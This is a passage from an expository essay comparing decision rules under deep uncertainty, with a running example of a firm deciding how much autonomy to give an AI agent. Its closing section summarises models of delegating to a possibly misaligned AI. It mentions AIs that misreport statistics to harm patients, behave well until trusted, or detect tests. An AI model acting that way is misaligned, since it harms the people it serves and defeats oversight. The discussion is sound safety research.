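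The philosophers Brian Skyrms and Nils-Eric Sahlin defended second-order probabilities by arguing that their spread can matter as well as their average. Mogensen and Thorstad reply that anyone who has second-order probabilities also has an ordinary probability for each scenario, though they do not call second-order probabilities useless.

Once the firm has those weights, it has little reason to count how many engineers' figures favour each option. Suppose again that nine engineers put the two faults at 1 and 0.5 per cent and a tenth puts them at 20 and 10. Nine of the ten sets of figures favour FULL. But FULL is better than BOUNDED by 1.07 million dollars a year on the nine engineers' figures and worse by 16.6 million on the tenth's, so BOUNDED has the better expected result. The count leaves out the size of the loss, which is the main concern with a severe failure.

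### Must the weights be probabilities?

Mogensen and Thorstad offer defenders of robust satisficing a possible reply. Savage's formula applies only if exactly one of the assignments is correct. The philosopher James Joyce holds that when evidence is incomplete, even an ideally rational person should have an equally incomplete opinion. On this view, the right response to the evidence is the whole set of assignments, and no single assignment is correct, so the weight on an assignment cannot be the probability that it is correct.

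This reply has limited reach because writers on deep uncertainty often call the probabilities "unknown", which suggests that a correct assignment exists. It also doesn't justify the more common practice of counting scenarios, since exactly one scenario is true. And if the weights don't indicate which assignment to believe, it is unclear why a policy should get credit for passing under more assignments, or why the weights should be equal.

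### Reporting conditions instead of counting

A better defence is that RDM does not have to count at all. The Inland Empire water agency learned that three conditions together usually made its plan fail. The share of runs that failed depended on how the analysts sampled the futures, but the agency could use the three conditions without trusting that share. Similarly, in the two-scenario example, FULL earns less than 7 million dollars when hidden faults exceed 2.7 per cent, and that threshold stays the same however many columns the firm draws.

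Analysts are counting runs again when they use an algorithm to find the conditions, because coverage and density are both shares of runs. Helgeson (2018), in *Structuring Decisions Under Deep Uncertainty*, describes a study of water demand in southern California with 16 uncertain inputs and 500 simulated futures. To represent the failures of the main plan, the analysts chose two groups of futures, defined by only three of the inputs, that together contained 75 per cent of the failures. But the plan succeeded in 37 per cent of the runs in one group and 39 per cent in the other, so a reader who took the groups as "the futures in which the plan fails" would be wrong about more than a third of the runs in each.

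Helgeson argues that these methods mainly help people work out which policies to compare and how to divide up the scenarios, before they apply any rule for choosing. In a simplified study of Boston's water supply, analysts asked what combinations of temperature and rainfall would leave the existing reservoirs with less than a 95 per cent chance of meeting demand in a given year. This divided all possible climates into two groups, which Helgeson labels "Too Dry" and "Wet Enough". Climate scientists then had to judge only how likely a "Too Dry" climate was, instead of forecasting the local climate in detail.

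The method still uses a probability here, but one that scientists are better able to give. The disadvantage is that a 90 per cent chance of meeting demand and a 30 per cent chance both count as "Too Dry". A firm worried about severe failures needs to distinguish a small shortfall from a ruinous loss.

The division also depends on which policy the analysts start with. If the server firm starts with FULL and asks where that policy's regret is at most 1 million, it gets two groups, SOUND and "some kind of fault". The second group merges RARE TRIGGER with HIDDEN FAULT, although the difference matters a great deal when choosing between APPROVAL and BOUNDED. Analysts can reduce this bias by repeating the exercise starting from each of the other policies, but they may then have several incompatible descriptions of the same decision.

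### Leaving the verdict to the decision-maker

Lempert and colleagues wrote in 2006 that RDM "does not determine the best strategy" but shows decision-makers the main trade-offs. If so, RDM gives no verdict in which a probability could be hidden. Mogensen and Thorstad answer that Lempert has also called robustness and satisficing particularly appropriate standards under deep uncertainty. They add that anyone designing a decision-support tool has to assume something about what makes a decision good in order to know what information to emphasise.

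Even if RDM doesn't settle the choice, the firm's directors have to make one. A director who sees that FULL fails when there is a hidden fault will probably ask how likely such a fault is, and may answer by instinct without telling anyone. Robalino and Lempert handled this well in their carbon tax study by stating how probable certain effects would have to be before a government should add the subsidy, which lets people debate the probability openly.

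*General-purpose institutional decisionmaking heuristics* defends the methods as practical procedures for making decisions, not as definitions of what makes a decision right. Someone can believe the right action is the one with the highest expected utility without believing that people should always calculate it. A parent who acts out of love will sometimes favour the family too much, but will probably do more good than one who calculates the expected value of every kindness. Similarly, an organisation might make better decisions with RDM than with a full probability model, which would be expensive to build and might fit accidental patterns in sparse data.

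If this is right, some arbitrary weighting is tolerable, since a rough procedure only has to work well. But then its defenders need evidence that it does. The paper observes that most reputable consultants often refuse to build a full probability model when uncertainty is especially deep. Their refusal shows that they distrust such models, but not that RDM produces better results.

### Why settle for good enough?

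Starr's criterion selects the policy that is best on the most assignments, whereas robust satisficing selects the one that is good enough on the most. Mogensen and Thorstad's second challenge is to explain why "good enough" should be the test. Simon's original reason for satisficing was to save effort. His satisficer examines options one at a time and stops at the first acceptable one, but people who use RDM compare policies side by side.

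The philosopher Michael Slote defended satisficing even when all the options are known. He argued that someone may rationally sell a house for a good price while knowing they could get a higher one with no extra trouble. By this reasoning, a government could rationally choose a climate plan that keeps emissions and costs within acceptable limits in enough futures, even if another plan would reduce both further in every future.

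The same thing can happen at the server firm. Suppose the standard is earning at least 3 million dollars a year, and the firm compares BOUNDED with the policy it dominates, which has results of 6, 3 and −10. Both policies pass in SOUND and RARE TRIGGER and fail in HIDDEN FAULT, so they tie. Mogensen and Thorstad suggest treating robust satisficing as only a necessary condition for a good choice. The firm would use it to make a shortlist, then remove any policy that another one dominates.

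That repair is easy to accept because, under a fixed standard, a dominated policy can tie with the policy that dominates it but never pass more often. But it leaves a more serious problem. A policy with results of 9, 3 and −100 also ties with BOUNDED, and BOUNDED does not dominate it because that policy earns 1 million more in SOUND. Under the standard, losing 100 million in HIDDEN FAULT counts the same as losing 8 million, so the firm would need a second standard that limits its losses.

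Mogensen and Thorstad also draw on voting theory to argue for satisficing. If each probability assignment is a voter, Starr's criterion resembles an election in which everyone votes for one candidate, so similar candidates can split the vote. Suppose the firm replaces BOUNDED with two almost identical versions that differ only in who reviews requests at night, and each is best on half of the assignments that favoured BOUNDED. Each version gets just under 33.3 per cent of the vote, and APPROVAL wins with 33.3 per cent. Robust satisficing resembles approval voting, in which people vote for every candidate they find acceptable. Most assignments that approve one version of BOUNDED would also approve the other, so the two would not split the vote.

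This advantage requires a fixed standard, such as a minimum profit. Analysts who use RDM usually define acceptable results by regret, which changes when someone adds an option. If the firm added AUDIT, the investigation that nobody intended to choose, APPROVAL would no longer meet the 1 million limit in any scenario.

Lempert and colleagues prefer regret because it helps decision-makers avoid choices that will look foolish in hindsight. Mogensen and Thorstad think protection against vote-splitting matters much more. They also argue that a fixed standard suits catastrophes better than regret does. If runaway warming made the Earth uninhabitable, we would call it a catastrophe even if we learned that nobody could have prevented it. Yet every policy would then have zero regret. They concede that another voting method might do better than approval voting without needing any standard of what is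 acceptable.

### Missing scenarios and chosen ranges

A scenario that nobody has imagined is missing from every method. It adds nothing to the expected loss, cannot be the worst case in maximin, and does not appear in any computer run. Lempert and colleagues encourage participants to add new futures and policies as the analysis proceeds, but some will still be missing.

Mogensen and Thorstad mention the argument that a policy which does well across many known scenarios will also do better in unknown ones, but they are unsure whether to endorse it. The argument is plausible for general precautions, such as good backups or a person who can stop the agent, because these help with many kinds of failure. It is less plausible for a policy that the firm has adjusted until it just passes the scenarios on its list.

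Even for factors that everyone has thought of, the result depends on how analysts sample them. Suppose the firm thinks an agent's failure rate lies between 1 in a million and 1 in 100 per run, and that FULL is acceptable only below 1 in 10,000. If the analysts space the rates evenly, FULL passes at about 1 per cent of the sampled rates. If they instead take the same number of samples from each tenfold range, FULL passes at half of them. Neither spacing is obviously neutral.

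The limits of the range matter too. Helgeson explains that the wider the range analysts give a factor, the more of the failures it tends to account for, and the more likely it is to appear in the final description of when a policy fails. Helgeson also describes a study of four reservoirs in Vietnam's Red River basin, where operators must balance electricity, irrigation and flood protection for Hanoi. One version of the analysis judged each set of operating rules by its tenth-worst result in 1,000 simulations. The researchers found that even subtle changes in how they set up the problem could significantly change the list of best rules.

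### What would settle the dispute

Anyone who chooses a policy because it passes in more scenarios has weighted the scenarios, and the policy can lose if the weights change. Analysts can check whether this matters in a particular case by dividing the scenarios differently, changing the spacing and ranges, and seeing whether the same policy still wins. If it does, people who disagree about the weights can still agree on the policy. If it doesn't, as in the firm's count with a regret limit of 1 million, the analysts should state the weights and defend them as they would probabilities.

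Whether RDM leads to better decisions than a best guess is an empirical question, as Lempert and colleagues said in 2006. According to Mogensen and Thorstad, the existing studies examine how people use and perceive the tools, not how their decisions turn out in the long run. Researchers could give the same problems to similar groups, have some groups use RDM and others use expected loss, and compare the results a few years later. Such a trial would show which method handles ordinary surprises better, but it would show much less about severe failures, because few or none would be likely to happen during the trial.

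## Do the methods choose different policies?

Researchers can run several methods on the same problem and compare the policies they select, rather than waiting years to compare results. If the methods select the same policy, people who disagree about which method to use can still agree on that policy.

### A lake with an unknown threshold

*Managing the Risk of Uncertain Threshold Responses* (Lempert and Collins, 2007) compares five ways of deciding how much pollution a lakeside town should allow. The town is like the one in Lempert's simulation of residents with conflicting values. Development adds phosphorus to the lake, which turns cloudy, perhaps permanently, above some unknown concentration. Two of the methods are maximising expected utility and following the precautionary principle. The other three are versions of robustness: giving up some performance under the best guess to be less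 sensitive to mistakes, getting acceptable results over many futures, and keeping options open.

In Lempert and Collins's study, the three versions of robustness led to similar strategies. *Robustness Metrics* (McPhail, Maier and colleagues, 2018) later described the study as showing that expected utility, precaution and RDM gave similar results. That goes further than Lempert and Collins, who concluded that a robust strategy may be preferable to the one with the highest expected utility if the uncertainty is deep enough and the town has enough options, so the two strategies cannot always be the same.

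ENGS 199.20's *Lab 4* (2025), a university course exercise, rebuilds the model and shows where they differ. If *X*<sub>*t*</sub> is the phosphorus concentration in year *t* and *L*<sub>*t*</sub> is the town's pollution, then

$$X_{t+1} = 0.2X_t + b_t + L_t + \begin{cases} 0 & \text{below the threshold}\\ 0.25 & \text{at or above it}\end{cases}$$

where *b*<sub>*t*</sub> is natural inflow, which averages 0.1. The extra 0.25 is phosphorus that a cloudy lake recycles.

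The town's best evidence suggests a threshold near 0.8, but it could be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.9. A town that fully trusts this evidence should start with pollution of 0.31 and increase it gradually. But at 0.31 the concentration moves towards (0.1 + 0.31)/0.8, or about 0.51. If the threshold is 0.3, the lake turns cloudy before the town has learned enough to stop. Even if the town then ended all pollution, the concentration would settle at about (0.1 + 0.25)/0.8 = 0.44, which is above the threshold, so the lake would stay cloudy.

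A cautious strategy starts at 0.01 and rises more slowly. In the lab's simulations, it does better than the ambitious strategy by 293 units of utility if the threshold is 0.3, and worse by 8 units if the threshold is 0.9. Lempert and Collins's first version of robustness weighs regret under the best guess against regret in the worst case:

$$V = z\,R_{\text{best}} + (1-z)\,R_{\text{worst}}$$

Here *z* is the town's confidence in its best guess, and a lower *V* is better. With the lab's two regrets, the ambitious strategy has the lower *V* only if 293(1 − *z*) is less than 8*z*, so *z* must be above about 97 per cent. The second version, which accepts any regret up to 12, also favours the cautious strategy. That strategy passes at every threshold the lab tried, while the ambitious one fails if the threshold is below 0.6.

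The lab's author could not fully reproduce the original results and estimated the cautious strategy's settings from a graph, so the exact figures are unreliable. But they suggest why the versions of robustness agreed. Caution sacrifices little, while a cloudy lake is a large loss, so any rule that gives real weight to the bad case will choose caution. The server firm's choice between FULL and BOUNDED is similarly lopsided. If these are the only two options, the largest regret is 92 for FULL and 2 for BOUNDED. But if the only two options are BOUNDED and APPROVAL, the largest regret is 6 for each.

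### Water shortages and carbon budgets

Other comparisons found more disagreement. Herman, Reed and colleagues (2015), in *How Should Robustness Be Defined for Water Systems Planning under Change?*, studied the water supply of the Research Triangle, a group of cities in North Carolina. Each water utility had to decide how close to failure its reservoirs could come before it restricted customers' use or bought water from a neighbour, and how much revenue to save or spend on insurance against drought costs.

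The study applied two measures based on regret and two based on satisficing. The regret measures tended to agree with each other, but changing the measure could change the plan. Reed and Herman (2016), in *Problem framing challenges for water systems planning under change*, report that the utilities wanted reliability above 99 per cent, restrictions in fewer than 20 per cent of years, and a limit on their worst-case costs. The analysts had built these requirements into one measure, which tested for all of them together. As expected, it selected a plan that met them, but the other measures selected plans that did not.

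Choices made earlier in the analysis also mattered, so two teams could use the same rule and still recommend different plans. Plans found by computer search were more robust than plans the analysts had specified in advance. Demand growth affected success more than rainfall and river flow did, so analysts who varied only the climate could have missed the main cause of failure.

Two more studies found that the rule mattered. According to McPhail and colleagues, Roach and colleagues (2016) compared info-gap theory with a count of acceptable scenarios and found that the choice between them could greatly influence the trade-offs water planners face. Drouet, Bosetti and Tavoni (2015), in *Selection of climate policies under the uncertainties in the Fifth Assessment Report*, ranked carbon budgets, which are limits on total emissions, by several rules, including maximin, expected utility and maxmin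 expected utility. They found that attitudes to uncertainty mattered as much as the much-debated discount rate, which sets how heavily to weigh the future. Some rules supported limiting warming to 2°C, but expected utility did not.

### The three moves in every rule

McPhail and colleagues explain such disagreements by dividing each rule into three steps. The analyst first decides whether to leave the results as they are, convert them to regrets or mark each as a pass or a fail. The analyst then chooses the scenarios to consider, and finally summarises their results in a single score.

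| Rule | Transform | Select | Summarise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin | Leave as they are | Worst scenario | Nothing to combine |
| Minimax regret | Convert to regret | Scenario with the largest regret | Nothing to combine |
| Hurwicz's rule | Leave as they are | Best and worst scenarios | Weighted average |
| Equal probabilities | Leave as they are | All scenarios | Average |
| Satisficing | Mark as pass or fail | All scenarios | Share of passes |

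For BOUNDED, the firm's payoff table gives results of 8, 4 and −8. Under maximin, the firm leaves these unchanged and selects the worst, so the score is −8. Under minimax regret, it first converts them to regrets of 2, 0 and 6, then selects the largest, so the score is 6. Both methods leave only one number, so the firm has nothing to summarise.

| Policy | Maximin score (higher is better) | Minimax regret score (lower is better) |
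|---|---:|---:|
| APPROVAL | −2 | 8 |
| BOUNDED | −8 | 6 |
| FULL | −100 | 98 |

The two rules differ in their first step, and this difference changes the choice from APPROVAL to BOUNDED. Choosing between the rules means deciding whether to count a loss that no policy could have avoided, a question the directors can discuss without formulas.

McPhail and colleagues also use the moves to suggest which rule suits which problem. A pass-or-fail rule suits a hard requirement, such as a city not running out of water. Regret suits planners who worry about paying for reservoirs that turn out to be unnecessary. The more severe the consequences of failure, the more attention the planner should give to extreme scenarios. This advice would lead the firm away from simple averages but would not help it choose between maximin and minimax regret, since McPhail and colleagues rate both as highly risk-averse.

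### Adelaide, Lake Como and a model of the Rhine

To see how often rules agree, McPhail and colleagues took every pair of policies in a problem and checked whether two rules put the pair in the same order. They did this for three water systems:

- In Adelaide, Australia, they compared 72 plans for adding desalination plants, rainwater tanks and other supplies, over 125 scenarios. The measure of success was the share of years in which supply met demand.
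- At Lake Como in Italy, they compared 19 ways of operating the lake over 28 climate scenarios. Farmers want the lake nearly full by early summer, but a full lake is more likely to flood the city of Como.
- On the Waas, an imaginary river based on part of the Rhine delta, they compared 11 long-term plans over 3,000 scenarios, and measured flood damage and deaths.

This table gives the percentage of pairs on which two rules agreed. "Maximax" uses only each policy's best result. The "90th percentile" version of minimax regret leaves out the tenth of scenarios where a policy's regret is highest, and uses its highest regret in the rest. "Undesirable deviations" adds up how far a policy's worse results fall below its own median.

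| Rules compared | Adelaide | Como, floods | Como, irrigation | Waas, damage | Waas, deaths |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Minimax regret and its 90th percentile version | 97 | 97 | 96 | 98 | 96 |
| Minimax regret and equal probabilities | 95 | 95 | 94 | 100 | 89 |
| Maximin and minimax regret | 46 | 98 | 90 | 98 | 89 |
| Maximin and maximax | 49 | 49 | 68 | 95 | 82 |
| Minimax regret and undesirable deviations | 63 | 97 | 6 | 87 | 89 |

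Most of the familiar rules agreed on most pairs. Maximin was the exception in Adelaide, where many plans never met demand in their worst scenario. Maximin ranked these plans as equal, although they performed very differently in other scenarios. It would also rank all the firm's policies as equal if a hidden fault bankrupted the firm under every one.

The 6 per cent for irrigation at Lake Como means the two rules rank the policies in almost opposite orders. The undesirable deviations rule compares each policy with its own median, so a policy that always does badly can score well because it is predictable. Some people use "robust" to mean insensitive to events, but a farmer would not want a policy that always leaves the fields dry.

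McPhail and colleagues identify two conditions that make agreement likely. The first is that the rules use similar moves, especially the third. A rule that averages results, for example, has little in common with one that measures whether a few results are far from the rest. The second is that the policies keep roughly the same order across the scenarios the rules consider. On the Waas, even maximin and maximax agreed on 95 per cent of pairs for flood damage, which suggests that plans that did best in good conditions also tended to do best in bad ones.

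They add that if one policy beats another in every scenario, all rules will rank the two in the same order. Apart from ties, this is true of maximin, minimax regret and averages, but not of rules that measure only the spread of results, some of which are in the study. If a policy earned 1 million dollars more in every scenario, its results would have the same spread, so these rules would not rate it any higher.

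Two rules can also agree on most pairs of policies and still select different policies. In the server firm's case, maximin ranks the policies APPROVAL, BOUNDED, FULL, while minimax regret ranks them BOUNDED, APPROVAL, FULL. They agree on two of the three pairs but select different policies. Satisficing with a standard of 3 million dollars ranks them BOUNDED, FULL, APPROVAL. It also agrees with minimax regret on two of the three pairs, but both rules select BOUNDED. Adelaide's 72 plans make 2,556 pairs, so 97 per cent agreement still leaves about 77 pairs in a different order, and the two best plans could be one of those pairs.

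The results also leave out satisficing, although McPhail and colleagues include it in their classification of rules. They exclude info-gap theory because it tests only errors around an expected future, which they consider unsuitable for deep uncertainty. Readers can therefore learn a good deal from the percentages about maximin, regret and averages, but nothing about satisficing, the rule that supporters of RDM most often recommend.

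### Does the agreement carry over to rare, extreme losses?

The methods can agree more easily on the water systems than on the server firm's problem. Adelaide's plans can do no worse than fail every year, and a slightly drier future usually makes a plan only slightly less reliable, so the tenth-worst scenario in a hundred is a fair guide to the worst. With a rare severe failure, a plan may do well in nearly all scenarios, including the tenth-worst, and be ruinous in a few.

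Suppose the firm tests its policies in 100 simulated futures, where 95 match SOUND, four match RARE TRIGGER and one matches HIDDEN FAULT. Maximin still selects APPROVAL and minimax regret still selects BOUNDED. But the 90th percentile version of minimax regret selects FULL, because FULL has no regret in 95 of the 100 futures, and it would do so even if a fault cost 100 billion dollars. The two regret rules agreed on at least 96 per cent of pairs in every water comparison, but here they agree on only one of three pairs.

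A climate study gives more direct evidence. *What are robust strategies in the face of uncertain climate threshold responses?* (McInerney, Lempert and Keller, 2012) uses an economic model of climate change in which warming could shut down a major Atlantic current. Its 2,662 scenarios combine 11 values for each of three uncertain quantities with two cases, one in which the current is sensitive to warming and one in which it isn't. The distributions include very high warming and very high damage at low probability.

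The policy that maximised expected utility cut emissions by about 15 per cent in 2015 and 40 per cent in 2100, and the risk to the current barely affected it. The policy based only on the average of the worst 1 per cent of scenarios cut emissions by more than 20 per cent in 2015 and about 80 per cent in 2100. So in a problem with extreme losses, two reasonable rules led to very different policies for the end of the century.

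McInerney and colleagues also tested two compromises. One takes a weighted average of the expected result and the average of the worst 1 per cent. The other maximises the expected result among policies whose worst 1 per cent stays above a minimum, much as the firm might first exclude any policy that could lose more than 10 million dollars. Both produced the same trade-off between typical and bad outcomes, and their policies were almost identical when they struck the same balance, so the choice of policy depended on how much weight the decision-maker gave to the worst cases rather than on the formula.

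At first, the world could improve its worst cases with little loss in the expected result, but the last small improvements meant sacrificing much more of it. The firm's policies follow the same pattern. On the pessimistic engineer's guess, moving from FULL to BOUNDED reduces the largest possible loss by $92 million and also improves the expected result. Moving from BOUNDED to APPROVAL reduces the largest loss by only another $6 million and costs an expected $5.76 million a year.

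The worst case also depends on how many scenarios the analysts run. When the distribution of outcomes has a fat tail, the worst result tends to keep getting worse as the sample grows, without converging. McInerney and colleagues therefore used the average of the worst 1 per cent of outcomes, which does converge. But the worst 1 per cent is meaningful only if the analysts have decided how likely each scenario is.

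The server firm could have this problem too. If HIDDEN FAULT appears in one simulated future in 100,000, a run of 1,000 futures has about a 1 per cent chance of including it, while a run of a million will almost certainly include it. If RARE TRIGGER appears in both runs, maximin will probably select BOUNDED after the small run and APPROVAL after the large one, even though nobody has learned anything new about the agent.

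The water planners could also simulate how reservoirs fill and rivers flood. The firm has no comparable simulator for the faults of a new AI agent. If any simulator it does use leaves out a fault, every rule may favour FULL, and their agreement will be no evidence that FULL is the right choice.

Some of the agreement should still carry over. When a policy risks an enormous loss for a small gain, rules that consider the worst scenarios will reject it despite their other differences, as the versions of robustness rejected heavy pollution of the lake. The firm can expect both maximin and minimax regret to reject FULL, provided its scenarios include the faults. Expected utility may not reject it, because the result depends on how likely the faults are. The water studies give no reason to expect the methods to agree on the choice between APPROVAL and BOUNDED, where the possible regrets are similar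 in size and the ranking changes between scenarios.

### Do people choose better with these methods?

People may use two methods differently even if both would in principle select the same policy. In *Testing the Scenario Hypothesis*, Gong, Lempert and colleagues (2017) asked participants to recommend a strategy for managing a fishery with several objectives and a very uncertain future. All participants explored a large set of strategies with a computer tool, which presented the uncertainty as scenarios to one group and as forecasts to the other.

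The group with scenarios was significantly more likely to choose strategies that performed well over the full range of uncertainties. Gong and colleagues attribute this largely to these participants paying more attention to the worst futures. According to the project plan, the Center for Research on Environmental Decisions' *Subaward*, earlier work suggested that scenarios help people design additional options. In the experiment, though, the two groups explored the options in similar ways and differed mainly in what they chose.

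The experiment is good evidence that the way analysts present uncertainty affects decisions. It doesn't show that the decisions were better, unless we already accept that a robust strategy is the right choice. Someone who trusted the forecasts could argue that the scenarios made participants worry too much about unlikely futures. The participants did not manage a real fishery, so there were no real outcomes to settle the disagreement.

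*Evaluating simulation-derived scenarios for effective decision support* (Parker, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2015) used behavioural experiments and interviews with decision-makers to evaluate scenario discovery, the search for conditions in which a policy fails. Lempert is an author of both studies. Experiments by researchers with no stake in the method would be more persuasive, especially if they scored each choice against events the participants could not foresee.

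Mogensen and Thorstad argue that the methods are too young to have a useful track record, because planners use them for policies whose effects take decades to appear. There is plenty of evidence that traditional methods do badly under deep uncertainty, but it does not favour RDM over other alternatives, including ones nobody has developed yet. Mogensen and Thorstad conclude that, for now, we can judge robust satisficing only by whether it makes sense in theory.

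## Formal models of how much to delegate to an AI

Some recent models analyze how much someone should delegate to an AI (that is, let it decide) when they don't know whether it shares their aims. This question is very close to the server firm's. None of these models requires a recorded failure rate, but each requires something in its place, usually another probability.

### Letting an AI choose whom to treat

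*Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2026) models a designer, such as a hospital, who must choose which patients get a risky treatment. Treating a patient is worth 1 if it helps and −1 if it harms, and leaving a patient untreated is worth 0.

The hospital divides its patients into groups, by age for example. It knows what share of each group the treatment would help, but not which patients. An AI may be able to tell from scans and test results. An aligned AI tries to maximise the hospital's payoff, and a misaligned one tries to minimise it. The hospital can't follow the AI's reasoning but can count treatments, so it sets a quota for each group and lets the AI choose the patients who fill it.

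Suppose the treatment would help 30 per cent of a group. Without the AI, the hospital should treat nobody, because treating everyone would give 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4. If the hospital relies on the AI, it sets the quota at 30 per cent. At best, the AI picks exactly the patients who would benefit, and at worst it picks only patients the treatment would harm.

If the treatment would help 70 per cent of the group, the hospital's best choice without the AI is to treat everyone, for a payoff of 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. With a quota of 70 per cent, a misaligned AI can treat the 30 per cent of patients who would be worse off, but it has to fill the rest of the quota with patients who benefit, so the payoff is 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1.

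| Share the treatment helps | Ignore the AI | Rely on it, worst case | Rely on it, best case |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 30% | 0 | −0.3 | 0.3 |
| 70% | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.7 |

In both groups, relying on the AI adds 0.3 in the best case and takes away 0.3 in the worst. Fudenberg and Liang prove that the possible gain equals the possible loss in every group when the AI's information is unrestricted. A smaller quota reduces both equally; in the first group, a quota of 15 per cent would halve them. A hospital that uses Hurwicz's rule should therefore rely on the AI completely if it puts less than half the weight on the worst case, and ignore the AI if it puts more.

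Without a quota, a misaligned AI could treat every patient in the first group whom the treatment harms, for a payoff of −0.7. Checking the AI's statistics would be a weaker safeguard. In the first version of Fudenberg and Liang's (2025) model, the AI reports predictions and the hospital acts on them. If 40 per cent of all patients would benefit, the AI could claim that two thirds of a subgroup containing 60 per cent of patients would benefit, and that nobody else would. This matches the known average, since two thirds of 60 is 40. But if nobody in that subgroup would benefit, the hospital harms 60 per cent of its patients. A quota of 40 per cent would have limited the harm.

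### Limiting what the AI can learn

The hospital can get better terms by restricting the AI's data. Fudenberg and Liang describe each set of data by a lower and an upper bound on a patient's chance of benefiting, given whatever the AI learns about that patient. If both bounds equal the group's average, the AI learns nothing from the data about who is more likely to benefit.

The best restrictions treat evidence of benefit and evidence of harm differently. When the treatment helps fewer than half the patients, the hospital should let the data show conclusively that a patient would benefit, but may limit how strongly the data can show that a patient would be harmed. When the treatment helps more than half, the hospital should do the reverse.

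Let *p* be the group's success rate and η the weight on the worst case. For a group with *p* below one half, and for intermediate weights, the best lower bound is

$$1-\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{2\eta}}$$

With *p* = 0.3 and η = 0.6, this is about 0.236. The data can then identify some patients who are sure to benefit, while every other patient appears to have the same 23.6 per cent chance of benefiting. For the group's average to be 30 per cent, the sure cases can make up at most 8.3 per cent of it, so the hospital sets the quota at 8.3 per cent. An aligned AI treats the sure cases, for a payoff of 0.083. A misaligned AI uses the quota on other patients, but some of them still benefit, so the payoff is 0.083 × (0.236 − 0.764) = −0.044. The possible gain is now almost twice the possible loss.

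In the 70 per cent group, the hospital gives the AI data it can use to identify patients who are sure to be harmed, and lets it exclude 8.3 per cent of the group. The payoff is between 0.356 and 0.483, compared with 0.4 for treating everyone.

As the hospital puts less weight on the worst case, it first relies on the AI in groups whose success rate is nearest one half. To see why, suppose it gives the AI just enough data to pick out a handful of sure cases. Each sure case that an aligned AI treats earns 1. In a group where the treatment helps 10 per cent, a misaligned AI that treats ordinary patients instead loses about 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 on each. In a group where it helps 48 per cent, the loss is only 0.52 − 0.48 = 0.04. A bad choice costs little when the treatment is nearly as likely to help as to harm. The same reasoning applies above one half, where the AI's task is to choose whom to leave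 out. In general, the hospital should rely on the AI to some extent if

$$\eta < \frac{1}{1+2\,|p-\tfrac12|}$$

In Fudenberg and Liang's example, the success rates are 52 per cent for patients aged 18 to 39, 70 per cent for those aged 40 to 75, and 10 per cent for older patients. These give limits on η of about 0.96, 0.71 and 0.56, respectively. As a hospital grew more cautious, it would stop relying on the AI for its oldest patients first and its youngest last.

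The server firm could apply the idea to a file store where it knows that 30 per cent of the files are waste. It could let the agent see which files are exact copies of others, which is nearly conclusive evidence of waste, but not which files the firm's biggest customers depend on. An agent that wanted to do damage would then have to delete files without knowing which were the most valuable.

### What the treatment model leaves out

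The model uses a weight η in place of a probability that the AI is misaligned, and η enters the calculation in the same way. A hospital with η = 0.6 chooses exactly as if the worst case had a 60 per cent chance and the best case a 40 per cent chance. If nobody can justify a weight, the model still rules out wasteful arrangements and shows how much worst-case loss each best-case gain requires, but it doesn't select an arrangement. It also requires the success rate of each group, which a hospital can measure. The firm could count how many files of a certain kind are waste, but it has no such count for severe failures.

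In the model, a harmful treatment loses as much as a helpful one gains. Suppose instead that a harmful treatment loses 100 and a helpful one still gains 1. With unrestricted information, relying on the AI in the 30 per cent group could still gain only 0.3 but could now lose 30, so the hospital should rely on it only if η is below 1 in 101. Restricting the data raises that limit only to about 1.4 per cent. People choosing between weights of 1 and 2 per cent would be in the same position as the firm's two engineers. Quotas also protect less when failures are severe. A cap on deletions limits the damage if each file matters a little, but not if one is the only copy of the customer database.

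In Fudenberg and Liang's model, the AI is either completely aligned or completely misaligned; they leave partial alignment for later work. They note in a newer version of the paper that an AI can be misaligned without being malicious, for instance if its developers trained it on a measurable stand-in for what they wanted. Such an AI would rarely make the worst possible choice for every patient. An agent in RARE TRIGGER behaves well almost all the time, so the model's worst case may be much too pessimistic about its ordinary work.

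The hospital also makes its decision only once. If it dealt with the AI repeatedly, it could learn from the results whether the AI was aligned, but it would risk early harm, as in any staged expansion of autonomy. A misaligned AI might also behave well until the hospital trusted it. Fudenberg and Liang cite work by Chen and colleagues on testing an AI without revealing which tasks are real. In that model, enough tests solve the problem if the AI has imperfect recall, but the method would be much weaker against an AI that can often tell when it is being tested. According to Knowledge Problem's *what transactive energy already knows*, Bergemann, Koh and Morris have since written a more general model of how to govern an agent whose abilities and aims nobody can fully observe.

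### Is imperfect alignment good enough?

People often delegate to someone whose interests differ from theirs. A client may use a financial adviser despite resenting the fees, because the adviser knows more. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) applies this reasoning to AI. It compares the expected result of delegating with that of deciding for ourselves, and considers three features of the agent: how accurate its beliefs are, how closely its values match ours, and what options it has (its reach).

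They first ask when someone should be willing to delegate every decision in some range, whatever it turns out to be. If the two parties have the same values, a 2021 theorem by Dorst and colleagues gives the answer. The person must "totally trust" the agent's beliefs. For any quantity *X* and any level *t*,

$$E[X \mid \text{the agent expects } X \text{ to be at least } t] \ge t$$

For example, if the server firm learned that the agent expected a plan to save at least a million dollars, the firm would also have to expect it to save at least a million.

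Herrmann and colleagues extend the theorem to agents with different values. Under some technical assumptions, it is rational for a person to delegate every decision only if they would come to share the agent's preferences once they learned exactly what it believed and valued. If the firm learned this and still preferred to keep a file that the agent preferred to delete, there would be some possible decisions that the firm should not delegate. Herrmann and colleagues conclude that delegating everything requires near-perfect alignment.

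The requirement is much weaker for particular tasks. Suppose Alice can buy a ticket that pays 1 dollar if it rains, and thinks rain is 50 per cent likely. Bob is badly underconfident. He puts the chance of rain at 60 per cent when rain is certain and at 40 per cent when it is certain to stay dry, and Alice knows this. At 55 cents, Alice would not buy on her own, but Bob would buy only when it will rain, so letting him decide earns her 45 cents half the time. Whatever the price, she never does worse by leaving the choice to him. Yet at 90 cents he would refuse tickets that she would buy if she knew his forecast. So she should delegate this kind of bet even though they would often disagree.

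An agent's reach can matter even if it is no wiser than the person delegating to it. In another example, Alice can choose from three boxes with uncertain payoffs, while Bob can choose from those three and two better ones. They have the same beliefs and values. Alice earns an average of 0.67 per box and Bob would earn 1.9 for her, so she should let him choose even if he keeps up to 1.23 per box as a fee. Herrmann and colleagues add that reach can make things much worse. An agent that can change a thousand machines at once can fix or cause a fault on all of them.

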